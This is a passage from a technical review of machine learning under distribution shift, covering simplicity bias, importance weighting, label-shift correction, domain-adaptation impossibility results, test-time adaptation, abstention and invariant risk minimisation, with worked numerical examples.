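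They then specified the direction of the shift but not its size. Robust satisficing could do better than DRO when the assumed size was much too small and demand was rising for the product with the costlier shortages. When demand rose mainly for the other product, both methods did increasingly worse than ordinary training as the assumed size grew. Overestimating a shift was also costly in a simulated chain of ten stores where the designer knew that demand would rise. When advance orders cost 5 per unit and emergency orders cost 30, DRO led to so much stock being ordered that it cost substantially more than ordinary training.

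### The preference built into neural networks

Even without an explicit penalty, neural networks tend to rely on simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces data sets designed to measure it. The paper defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. In one data set, each feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. The simplest feature separates the two classes at a single threshold, while the values of every other feature fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a boundary needs four pieces.

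Shuffling a feature's values across examples breaks its link with the label, so a drop in performance shows that a trained network uses that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature.

They found the same with images. Each picture in their MNIST-CIFAR data set combines a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy when it trained on them without the digits. Squared penalties and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not remove the bias. Ensembles and adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not get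 networks to use the complex features either. Like the snow behind the huskies, the digits are simple and predict the label perfectly in training, but they may be useless at test time.

Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even when Q equals P. In another experiment, a classifier using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any single complex feature could reach 100%. The networks relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% on new data, although Shah and colleagues had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and the strength of the squared penalty. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the training examples that the simple feature misclassifies.

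Later work qualifies this account. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites a finding by Hermann and colleagues that a network's use of a feature depends on both how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks trained to distinguish textures learned from a few coarse patterns, although the many fine patterns predicted the label better. Once the coarse patterns reduce the training error, too little of the training signal remains for the network to learn the fine ones.

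Examples that contradict the shortcut can counteract this. *When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes that after a network has fitted the examples that agree with a shortcut, the few that contradict it make up a larger share of the remaining training signal, and that in capable networks this can be enough to overcome the bias. The husky collection has no contradicting examples.

The optimiser matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, with Muon, a newer optimiser, on digit images that contain one spurious pixel. SGD concentrates on the most prominent feature, while Muon learns several at once. After the shift, SGD does better if the pixel is faint, because the digit is then more prominent, and Muon does better if the pixel is bright. The pixel's brightness has much the same role as the choice of feet or yards as the unit.

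Networks can also learn features they usually ignore. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a spectral method that gets networks to learn from the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. This makes more information available, but there is still no evidence about whether a network that has learned both the digits and the photographs should follow the digit or the photograph when they conflict, as when a 0 appears with a truck.

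### When does simplicity favour the stable feature?

A simple shortcut may lose its advantage as the amount of data grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its training labels. For N examples and a candidate model p, the part of the cost that depends on the model is

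L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible prediction.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.2 excess bits to encode each label, while a rule based on the animal takes 1,100 bits and uses 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total description up to 10,000 examples, and the animal rule does after that. A third rule infers where each picture was taken and uses everything that predicts the label there. It takes 6,100 bits and uses 0.05 excess bits per label, so its total is the shortest beyond 100,000 examples, but it may fail in a new place. The preference for short descriptions therefore selects the stable feature, the animal, only between 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

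Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks. Colour is easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks are harder to use because the network has to memorise many arbitrary patterns, and the difficulty grows with the number of patterns. They report that networks move between features in the order the theory predicts. This supports a qualified case for limiting complexity, or even the amount of data, when the unreliable features are the complex ones.

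If the two features coincide perfectly, more data cannot produce the crossover. When every husky is on snow, the white-pixel rule and the dog rule use equally few excess bits per label, so the rule with the shorter description is preferred at every N. Marty and colleagues also note, as Ebtekar and colleagues do, that description length depends on the learner's prior knowledge.

### A bound that survives the shift

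Bushnaq's 2025 post *From SLT to AIT* derives a guarantee for Bayesian learning that does not require training and test data to come from the same distribution. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight on every candidate predictor and, after each label, increases the weight of those that gave that label a high probability. Loss is measured in bits, so the learner's loss is one bit on a label it gave probability 1/2 and two bits on a label it gave probability 1/4.

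Let w be the starting weight on some good predictor q. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of labels is a weighted average over all candidates, so it is at least w times the probability that q gives. Taking logarithms,

learner's total loss ≤ q's total loss + log₂(1/w).

The last term is the description length of q. The argument does not depend on where the inputs come from, so the distribution can change at any point in the sequence.

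For neural networks, w becomes the share of weight space in which the network's outputs stay close to those of q, and the bound includes a small tolerance for the difference. The outputs must stay close on every input the learner might receive, whereas the usual theory requires this only on average over P. If the designer knows that some inputs, such as extremely bright images, will never occur, the requirement is weaker and the bound can be tighter.

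The inequality assumes that labels keep arriving after the shift. Suppose a learner starts with weight 2⁻²⁰ on the white-pixel rule and 2⁻⁴⁰ on the dog rule, and the training data eliminate every other rule. The learner incurs a log loss of about 20 bits in training and ends with about a million times as much weight on the white-pixel rule as on the dog rule. It therefore gives the correct label for the first husky on grass a probability of about one in a million, which adds about 20 bits. That label eliminates the white-pixel rule, and the learner makes no further errors. The total loss is 40 bits, exactly the description length of the dog rule.

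A frozen model never receives that label. It makes the same 20-bit error on every husky on grass, so a thousand of them add up to 20,000 bits. The bound does not cover those losses, and it does not rule out the first error even for a learner that keeps updating. The bound is most useful for systems that get regular feedback and can tolerate some early mistakes.

Bushnaq leaves open how closely the inductive biases of real network architectures resemble a bias toward short programs, and how to estimate the description length in practice. Real networks also learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, although *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that the two behave similarly.

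### Is simplicity a good default?

The strongest evidence for simplicity priors is that neural networks work on new data. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* compares a network with 500,000 parameters to a polynomial of degree 500,000, each fitted to 50,000 data points. We would expect the polynomial to do very badly on new inputs, but a network of that size does well on MNIST. According to the post, far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training usually ends at a simple function that fits the data.

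Regularisation also helps under a known shift. Besides the two husky rules, countless absurd rules fit the training pictures, and a preference for simplicity removes nearly all of them without any effort from the designer. If only two serious candidates remain, one bit of knowledge about the shift is enough to choose between them.

The same post also argues that a Bayesian guarantee means little unless the designer believes the learner's starting weights suit the problems it will meet, because the guarantee only shows that the learner will do well relative to those weights. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features tend to be simple. If so, simplicity bias makes things worse in the very cases that matter here. But this is a hypothesis about typical tasks, and it has exceptions. Ordinary training's preference for colour suited one of the two sets of coloured digits, for example. A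 designer could penalise the simpler feature instead, but that would fail on tasks like identifying ripe tomatoes, where the simpler feature, colour, is the right one to use.

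## When is it enough to know the test inputs or the class proportions?

Unlabelled test photographs, or a forecast of how many of them will show huskies, can be enough when the shift only changes how common each kind of example is. Both contain information about the test distribution, whereas a complexity penalty contains such information only if the designer puts it there. Both are often easy to get before anyone has labelled a test example.

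### Weighting the training examples

Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of an input x under P and Q. The risk under Q is

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) · q(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Suppose that the label rule is unchanged, so q(y | x) = p(y | x), and that there is overlap, so p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) then gives

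R_Q(f) = Σ p(x) · p(y | x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y).

This is an average over P with each loss weighted by q(x)/p(x), so the designer can estimate it from training examples. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it needs both assumptions. If P never produces a husky on grass, there is no training example to weight more heavily.

Suppose instead that 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs are taken at night, and nothing else changes. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each day photograph gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If the designer doesn't know these percentages but has unlabelled test photographs, they can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, using equal numbers of each. For an input x, the ideal classifier outputs the probability s = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x))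 that x came from the test set, so the weight q(x)/p(x) equals s/(1 − s).

Weighting corrects the average but makes it noisier. If losses vary equally by day and by night, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average over

(Σw)² / Σw²

examples. For 1,000 photographs split 95/5 this is 1,000²/(50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526²), or about 190. Fifty night pictures supply half of the total weight, so any peculiarity they share has a large effect. With only ten night pictures in the thousand, the same correction leaves the equivalent of about 40 examples.

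Weighting the training examples to match the test inputs changes the fitted rule when the model cannot label every input correctly. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) presents a 2012 result whose simplest case has three points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. All three are equally common in training, and a rule with a single threshold must get at least one of them wrong. A threshold at −0.5 is perfect if the test data contain only −1 and 0, and a threshold at 0.5 is perfect if they contain only 0 and 1. A learner restricted to such rules cannot guarantee a test error below one half from any number of training examples, but it can choose the right threshold after seeing a few unlabelled test inputs. A more flexible model could label all three points correctly, so it would not need the weights.

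### Why the weights fade in large networks

Large neural networks are usually flexible enough to fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how importance weights affect such networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

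The networks also tended to agree on individual pictures. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which hides some disagreement. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small re-run, reached similar conclusions.

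A two-point example shows why this happens. A point at 0 has label −1, a point at 4 has label +1 and a weight of 9, and the model outputs a(x − b), where b is the threshold and a is the slope. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual cross-entropy loss once the points are correctly classified, training minimises

exp(−ab) + 9 · exp(−a(4 − b)).

For a given slope a, the best threshold is b = 2 − ln 9/(2a), which is 0.90 at a = 1, 1.89 at a = 10 and 1.99 at a = 100. Since a steeper slope always lowers the loss on points already on the right side, training keeps raising a, and the threshold drifts back to the midpoint, where it would be without weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect in larger models.

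This explains several of Byrd and Lipton's other findings. A squared penalty restored part of the effect of weighting because it keeps the slope from growing without limit, while dropout, which does not limit the slope, restored none of it. Removing examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, also changed the predictions. But cutting the 1,000 photographs down to equal numbers of day and night would leave only 100, fewer than the effective sample size of 190 under weighting. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain.

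Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the loss, and replace it with one that falls more slowly. If the loss in the two-point example is 1 divided by the margin, training minimises

1/(ab) + 9/(a(4 − b)),

and the best threshold is 1 at every slope. They prove that such losses keep the influence of the weights in linear models. In a label-shift problem where the usual boundary has a test error of at least 1/8, theirs has an error that shrinks towards zero with more data. The best weights in that problem are surprisingly large, though: if one class is ten times rarer in training, the theory calls for a weight near 1,000 and not 10. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

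The early effect of weights may be useful in itself. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With weights, the network learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so the benefit depends on stopping before then. Many practical runs stop early. Byrd and Lipton note that practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, while the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

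Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is a principled way to choose the stopping time or the strength of the penalty. The original identity suggests one, because it holds for any fixed model, however it was trained. A designer who knows the weights can compute the weighted error on held-out training examples and pick the setting with the lowest error. The smaller effective sample limits the precision of this estimate, so 1,000 held-out photographs split 95/5 would measure an error rate of 10% with a standard error of about two percentage points.

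### Correcting for new class proportions

Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, so q(x | y) = p(x | y). By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y), and the same holds under Q. Dividing one by the other gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y)/p(y).

The designer can apply this correction to the outputs of a finished model without retraining it. Suppose that huskies and other dogs were equally common in training, that the model gives a photograph a 0.80 probability of showing a husky, and that only 10% of the test photographs show huskies. The two terms are 0.80 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.16 for husky and 0.20 × 0.90/0.50 = 0.36 for not husky. The corrected probability of a husky is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, so the best guess changes from husky to not husky.

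The correction works on the model's probabilities, so their accuracy matters. Suppose the model outputs 0.80 for photographs that show a husky 90% of the time. The correct probability for these photographs after the shift is 0.50. The model's error may do no harm before the shift, since 0.80 and 0.90 both lead to the label "husky", but it can cause wrong labels once the threshold has moved.

The designer can also estimate the new proportions from unlabelled test inputs. Suppose that on held-out training data the classifier labels 90% of huskies as huskies, and also 20% of other dogs. Under label shift these two rates stay the same. If the classifier then calls 41% of the test photographs huskies, the true share π satisfies

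0.90π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.41,

which gives π = 0.30. With several classes, the same calculation uses the full table of which classes the model confuses with which. A common alternative starts from the training proportions, corrects each test prediction, averages the corrected predictions to get new proportions, and repeats until they stop changing.

A worse classifier gives a less precise estimate of π. With 1,000 test photographs, the 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Dividing by the difference between the two rates (0.7) gives a standard error of 2.2 points for π. If the rates were 55% and 45%, it would be about 16 points.

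A bigger danger is that the calculation can return a plausible answer even when the assumption behind it is false. Suppose the share of huskies really is 30%, but a new camera raises the proportion of other dogs that the classifier mistakes for huskies from 20% to 30%. The classifier then labels 48% of the dogs as huskies, and the formula gives a share of 40%.

### Knowing the background proportions, or only an average

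Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extend label shift to cases where the class proportions stay the same but the link between the class and something else changes. Write z for that nuisance factor, such as the background. They assume that pictures with the same label and background look the same under P and Q, so only the shares of the combinations change. A model trained to predict both y and z then needs the correction

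q(y, z | x) ∝ p(y, z | x) · q(y, z)/p(y, z),

and adding up over z gives the probability of each label.

For example, suppose the training data are 45% huskies on snow, 5% huskies on grass, 5% greyhounds on snow and 45% greyhounds on grass, while all four combinations are equally common at test. For a photograph that clearly shows grass, the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a husky on grass and 0.7 to a greyhound on grass. Multiplying each by the ratio of its test proportion to its training proportion gives 0.3 × 0.25/0.05 = 1.5 and 0.7 × 0.25/0.45 = 0.39, so after normalising, the probability of a husky rises from 0.30 to 0.79. Correcting for the breed proportions alone would change nothing, since each breed makes up half the data in both training and test.

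Sun and colleagues estimate the new shares from unlabelled test inputs using the repeated correction described above. The method still needs training data with background labels and examples of every combination of class and background. If every training husky is on snow, p(husky, grass) is zero and the correction is undefined.

Sometimes the designer knows only an average, such as the mean age of the dogs. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, choose the distribution closest to P in relative entropy among those that match the known averages. They then use distributionally robust optimisation to guard against the errors of a limited sample. The night photographs are a special case, because the share of night pictures is the average of a quantity that is 1 at night and 0 by day. The method gives the same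 weights of 10 and 0.53.

In less simple cases, the missing information has to come from the principle of staying close to P. If dogs aged one, two and three are equally common in training and the average age at test is 2.5, the closest distribution has shares of about 12%, 27% and 62%. But shares of 25%, 0% and 75% would also give an average age of 2.5, as would 0%, 50% and 50%. A designer who knows that two-year-old dogs will be absent should add that as another constraint.

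### What unlabelled test inputs cannot settle

The identity behind importance weighting makes it look as if an unchanged label rule does most of the work. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that on its own it does surprisingly little. In their set-up, the learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and compares itself with the best rule in some fixed collection. They examine three assumptions:

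- Covariate shift: the label of any given input is the same under P and Q.
- Small distance: P and Q give similar probabilities to every region where two rules in the collection disagree.
- Small joint error: some single rule in the collection does well under both P and Q.

If d is the distance and λ is the lowest possible sum of the two errors, then every rule f in the collection satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + λ + d.

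A small distance d and a small joint error λ are therefore enough for ordinary training to succeed. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if either is missing, assuming covariate shift does not make up for it. For every algorithm, there is then a task on which its error rate is at least one half with probability at least one half. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate d, but λ depends on the test labels.

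In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, the training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all with label 0, and the test inputs lie at even multiples, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels, and the distance between the two distributions is tiny. But a rule with one threshold that fits the training data gets nearly every test input wrong. The training and test inputs don't overlap in this example, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each test input a tiny probability in training would restore overlap without changing the outcome.

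They also construct two tasks that no learner can tell apart. In one instance of the construction, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The available rules give label 1 below a threshold and label 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, because this misclassifies only the top tenth of the training inputs. Reweighting keeps only the training examples above 0.9 and puts the threshold at 1.

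| Labels of the test inputs | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

Both rows have the same training examples and unlabelled test inputs. In the second row, the label rule has changed for inputs between 0.9 and 1, so reweighting fails because its main assumption is false. This limits what the two rows show about reweighting under a genuine covariate shift. In the theorem, however, Ben-David and colleagues keep the label rule fixed and get the same ambiguity by placing training and test inputs at different points in that interval. This is the earlier two-worlds argument, except that the worlds now also share the unlabelled test inputs.

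The first row also shows that some tasks can be solved without a small distance. Reweighting succeeds there despite a large distance because the label rule holds and the training data cover the test region well. The theorem is about which assumptions guarantee success on every task that satisfies them.

### How many examples does overlap require?

Even with good overlap and an unchanged label rule, the number of examples can be impractical. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove this for a case that looks very easy. There are N possible inputs, the training distribution gives each test input at least half of its test probability, and the designer knows that all test inputs have the same label. The only question is whether that label is 0 or 1, so one labelled test example would answer it. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, a learner without one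 needs at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

examples in total, labelled and unlabelled, to get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose half of the N inputs have label 1, in no particular pattern, and the test inputs all come from one of the two halves. The learner can't infer one input's label from another's, so it can learn the test label only if the same input appears in both samples. If the inputs are pictures of 40 black or white pixels, N is about 1.1 trillion. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner needs more than 800,000 examples to choose between two rules.

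Real labels are less erratic than this, since similar pictures usually show the same breed. Ben-David and Urner also give an algorithm that uses such knowledge. It divides the input space into small boxes, discards training examples from boxes that contain no test inputs, and fits a rule to the rest. If labels do not change within a box, it needs about as many labelled examples as ordinary learning does. The large sample can then consist mainly of unlabelled test inputs, which are usually cheaper. But the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for photographs the designer would need a much more compact description than the pixels.

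### Matching the two distributions inside a network

Many methods try to learn a compact representation whose distribution is the same for training and test inputs. A network maps each input to a representation, a classifier learns to predict the training labels from it, and an extra term in the loss rewards matching the two distributions. The matching is meant to make a classifier that works on training inputs also work on test inputs. These methods seem especially attractive without overlap, where importance weights do not exist.

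In the dog example, suppose that half the training pictures show huskies on snow and half show greyhounds on grass, while half the test pictures show huskies on grass and half show greyhounds on snow. A representation that keeps only the background matches perfectly across the two sets, because both are half snow and half grass. One that keeps only the dog also matches perfectly, because both sets are half huskies and half greyhounds. Both representations predict every training label, so the training objective gives them the same score, but the background representation gets every test label wrong and the dog representation gets every one right. In the terms of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, both maps bring test inputs close to training inputs, but only the dog map brings together inputs with the same label.

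*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) makes this point with a simple counterexample. Redko and colleagues report that Johansson and colleagues (2019) trace part of the problem to information the representation throws away. The error bound from Johansson and colleagues includes a term for this loss, but unlabelled data cannot reveal its size.

Matching can also do harm when the class proportions change. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in the training and test sets, any classifier built on it labels the same share r of pictures "husky" in both. If huskies make up 50% of the training pictures and 10% of the test pictures, the training error is at least |r − 0.5| and the test error at least |r − 0.1|, so the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage points whatever r is. A designer who expects the class proportions to change should correct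 for the change before matching, or avoid exact matching.

### Measuring the uncertainty that is left

The impossibility results assume the worst about how labels behave outside the training data. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead give the learner a prior: a probability for each combination of training distribution, test distribution and labelling rule. After seeing labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, the learner discards the combinations that do not fit them and updates the probabilities of the rest. The best prediction for each test input is then its most probable label. The paper measures the task's difficulty by the average entropy of these label probabilities over the test inputs, which is zero if every test label is certain.

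In one of their examples, inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. All directions of the line are equally likely, and the training inputs cover one quarter of the circle. If the test inputs cover the opposite quarter, the learner can predict the labels perfectly, because points on opposite sides of the centre always have opposite labels. If the test inputs cover a neighbouring quarter, and all training inputs have the same label, the line could cross that quarter anywhere, so the best possible guess is wrong 25% of the time on average.

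Neither test set overlaps with the training data, and the easier one is farther away. A measure based only on distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, therefore ranks the two tasks in the wrong order. The farther test set is easier because we know that the boundary is a straight line through the centre.

Unlabelled test inputs can reveal the labelling rule if the prior links the two. In another of their examples, the test inputs form a vertical segment at an unknown height, and the true boundary always passes through the middle of that segment. The training labels show which side of the boundary is positive and the test inputs show where the boundary is, so together they determine every test label.

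The measure is less encouraging for the huskies. A designer who thinks the dog rule is twenty times as likely as the white-pixel rule has about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the label of a husky on grass. Unlabelled pictures of huskies on grass do not change those odds unless the designer believes such pictures are more likely under one rule than under the other. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot state a precise prior, so the measure is probably more useful for comparing possible sources of training data than for calculating an exact error rate.

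### Adapting after deployment

Test inputs may also become available only after training. Test-time adaptation then adjusts the model to these inputs without their labels. One version recomputes the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. Suppose a feature has values near 2 for huskies and near −2 for other dogs, with the threshold at 0, and a new camera adds 1.5 to every value. If a batch of test pictures contains equal numbers of both classes, subtracting the batch average removes the change.

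The adjustment is wrong if the average has moved for another reason. With the old camera, a batch of only huskies has an average of 2. Subtracting it puts the huskies around the threshold, so the model gets about half of them wrong. Without adapting, it would have classified nearly all of them correctly. The designer can't tell from the average alone whether the camera or the mix of breeds has changed, so they have to know which of them can change.

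Several methods go further and update the model's parameters:

- Entropy minimisation, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced for this purpose in *Tent* (2020), adjusts the network so that its predictions on test inputs become more confident. This tends to move the boundary into gaps between clusters of inputs.
- Test-time training, from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), gives the network a second task that needs no human labels, such as working out how far someone has rotated a picture. The network keeps practising this task on test inputs, which also changes the layers it uses for the main task.
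- Adaptive risk minimisation, from Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), rehearses the adaptation during training. The model receives unlabelled batches from different groups, adapts to each, and learns from its errors after adapting.

*Tent* reduced errors on standard benchmarks of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. This kind of shift is favourable because a blurred husky still resembles other huskies more than greyhounds. Under other shifts, confident predictions may be wrong. If the new camera added 5 to the feature instead of 1.5, both classes would lie far above the threshold. The model would confidently call every dog a husky, and entropy minimisation would barely change the model. A network that follows the white-pixel rule is just as confident that a husky on grass is not a husky, and adaptation would make it more confident.

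Entropy is also at its lowest when the model gives every input the same label with full confidence, so minimising it can make a working model predict a single class. Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found such collapses when batches were very small, when they mixed several kinds of corruption, and when the class proportions changed over time. These conditions are common in deployed systems but rare in the benchmarks where the methods first did well.

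Language models show a similar pattern. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) trained models on unlabelled mathematics problems by rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts, and reported large gains on competition problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) also found that rewarding agreement worked well at first, but could later favour answers that were consistent and wrong. Majority votes help when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Whether this holds on the test problems again depends on their labels.

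### Declining to answer

If some test inputs are too different from the training data, the model can abstain on them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) shows that abstaining makes guarantees possible for any pair of training and test input distributions. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and an adversary may have chosen the test inputs. The guarantees assume that the correct rule belongs to a known collection of limited complexity. With enough data, the learner misclassifies only a small share of the test inputs and rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution.

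The method looks for rules that fit the training data about as well as the chosen rule but disagree with it on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. This works well for the huskies. If huskies on grass make up 5% of the test photographs, and the dog rule and the white-pixel rule agree on the rest, the classifier abstains on the huskies on grass and labels the other photographs. The designer does not have to know which rule is right, or even that the background is the problem.

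The guarantee does not limit how often the classifier abstains under Q. If every test photograph shows a husky on grass, the classifier may abstain on all of them. It is also difficult to compute, because the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues needs a subroutine that finds good rules despite arbitrary label noise, which is hard even for simple collections of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces this requirement to a subroutine that tolerates noise on only one side, and proves that learning with such noise is equivalent to learning with the guarantee.

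A related approach makes one decision about the whole test set. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) has the learner run a check on the training data and the unlabelled test inputs. If the check passes, the learner returns a classifier with a guarantee of low test error; if not, it may refuse to return one. To rule out a learner that always refuses, the check must pass with high probability when the test inputs follow the training distribution.

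These guarantees all require a rule that holds under both distributions, so they offer no protection on the coloured digits. The test images there look like training images, so nothing about them would lead a classifier to abstain. For the huskies, abstention at least picks out the photographs on which the two rules disagree, and a person who labels one of them gives the designer the evidence to choose between the rules.

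## Can several training environments reveal which relations will hold?

Training data can contain the evidence for choosing between two rules if it records where each example came from. For example, if pictures of cows are labelled by country, a learner can detect that the link between cows and grass varies between countries, and stop relying on it.

This requires two pieces of prior knowledge. The first is how the data is divided into environments, which cannot be inferred from the pooled data, as the ZIN example showed. The second is the belief that relations that held in every training environment will also hold at test. A designer who expects the background to change can look for environments with different backgrounds, such as photographs from a warmer country.

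### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns the idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. For every possible set of features, the procedure tests whether the label depends on that set in the same way in all environments. It then returns only the features common to every set that passed.

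For example, suppose two clinics want to predict a dog's true weight using the weight expected for its height and the reading of a cheap scale. The true weight differs from the expected one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The scale adds a random error with the same standard deviation, and also reads 1 kg too high at the first clinic and 1 kg too low at the second. The dogs at the first clinic vary more in size.

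| Features used | Same relation at both clinics? |
|---|---|
| None | No, because weights vary more at the first clinic |
| Expected weight | Yes |
| Scale reading | No |
| Both | No |

The procedure returns the expected weight. It also has a probability of at least 95% of returning only direct causes, provided that the environments do not change how the label depends on its direct causes and that each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, the set of direct causes passes its test with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, every returned feature is a direct cause, because the procedure returns only features that belong to every set that passed.

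The procedure may leave out right features, although it protects against including wrong ones. If the dogs at both clinics varied equally in size, the empty set would pass too, and the procedure would return nothing. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment. Changes can also cancel out. In an example from Peters and colleagues, the label is X₂ + X₃ plus noise, and X₃ is −X₂ plus noise. Setting X₂ to zero in one experiment and X₃ to zero in another leaves the label's distribution unchanged, so the empty set passes although both features are causes.

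In linear models with Gaussian noise, the right features are provably identifiable if a separate experiment shifts each feature away from its usual average. One extra environment can also be enough if it randomly disturbs all the features at once. The learner does not need to know which features an experiment affected, as long as the experiment did not act directly on the label.

Merging two environments keeps the guarantee but may identify fewer features. Splitting one environment also keeps the guarantee if the split uses something the label cannot influence, such as an earlier event.

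In their gene data, for example, the activity of one yeast gene varied more after experimenters knocked out other genes than in undisturbed cells. Given the activity of a second gene, however, the difference between the two conditions was no longer significant, so the second gene counted as a possible cause of the first.

With 20 features, there are already more than a million subsets of them to test. Photographs raise a further problem, because no column in the data represents the dog or the background.

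### Learning the features as well

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced, learns the features instead of choosing from a list. A network Φ maps each input to a representation, and a function w maps the representation to a prediction. Writing R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

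With squared error, the condition means that the average label for a given value of the representation is the same in every environment. This is less strict than the test of Peters and colleagues, which also requires the errors to have the same distribution. The condition is stricter than minimising the loss in the worst training environment, which Arjovsky and colleagues show amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments.

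The exact problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains another minimisation. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and penalises the network if rescaling its outputs would reduce the loss in some environment:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

A two-feature version of the coloured digits illustrates the effect of the penalty, with all values coded as −1 or 1 and half the squared error as the loss. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. If the model outputs c times the colour, the derivatives in the two environments are c(c − 0.8) and c(c − 0.6), which are both zero only at c = 0. If it outputs c times the shape, both derivatives are c(c − 0.5), so they are also zero at c = 0.5.

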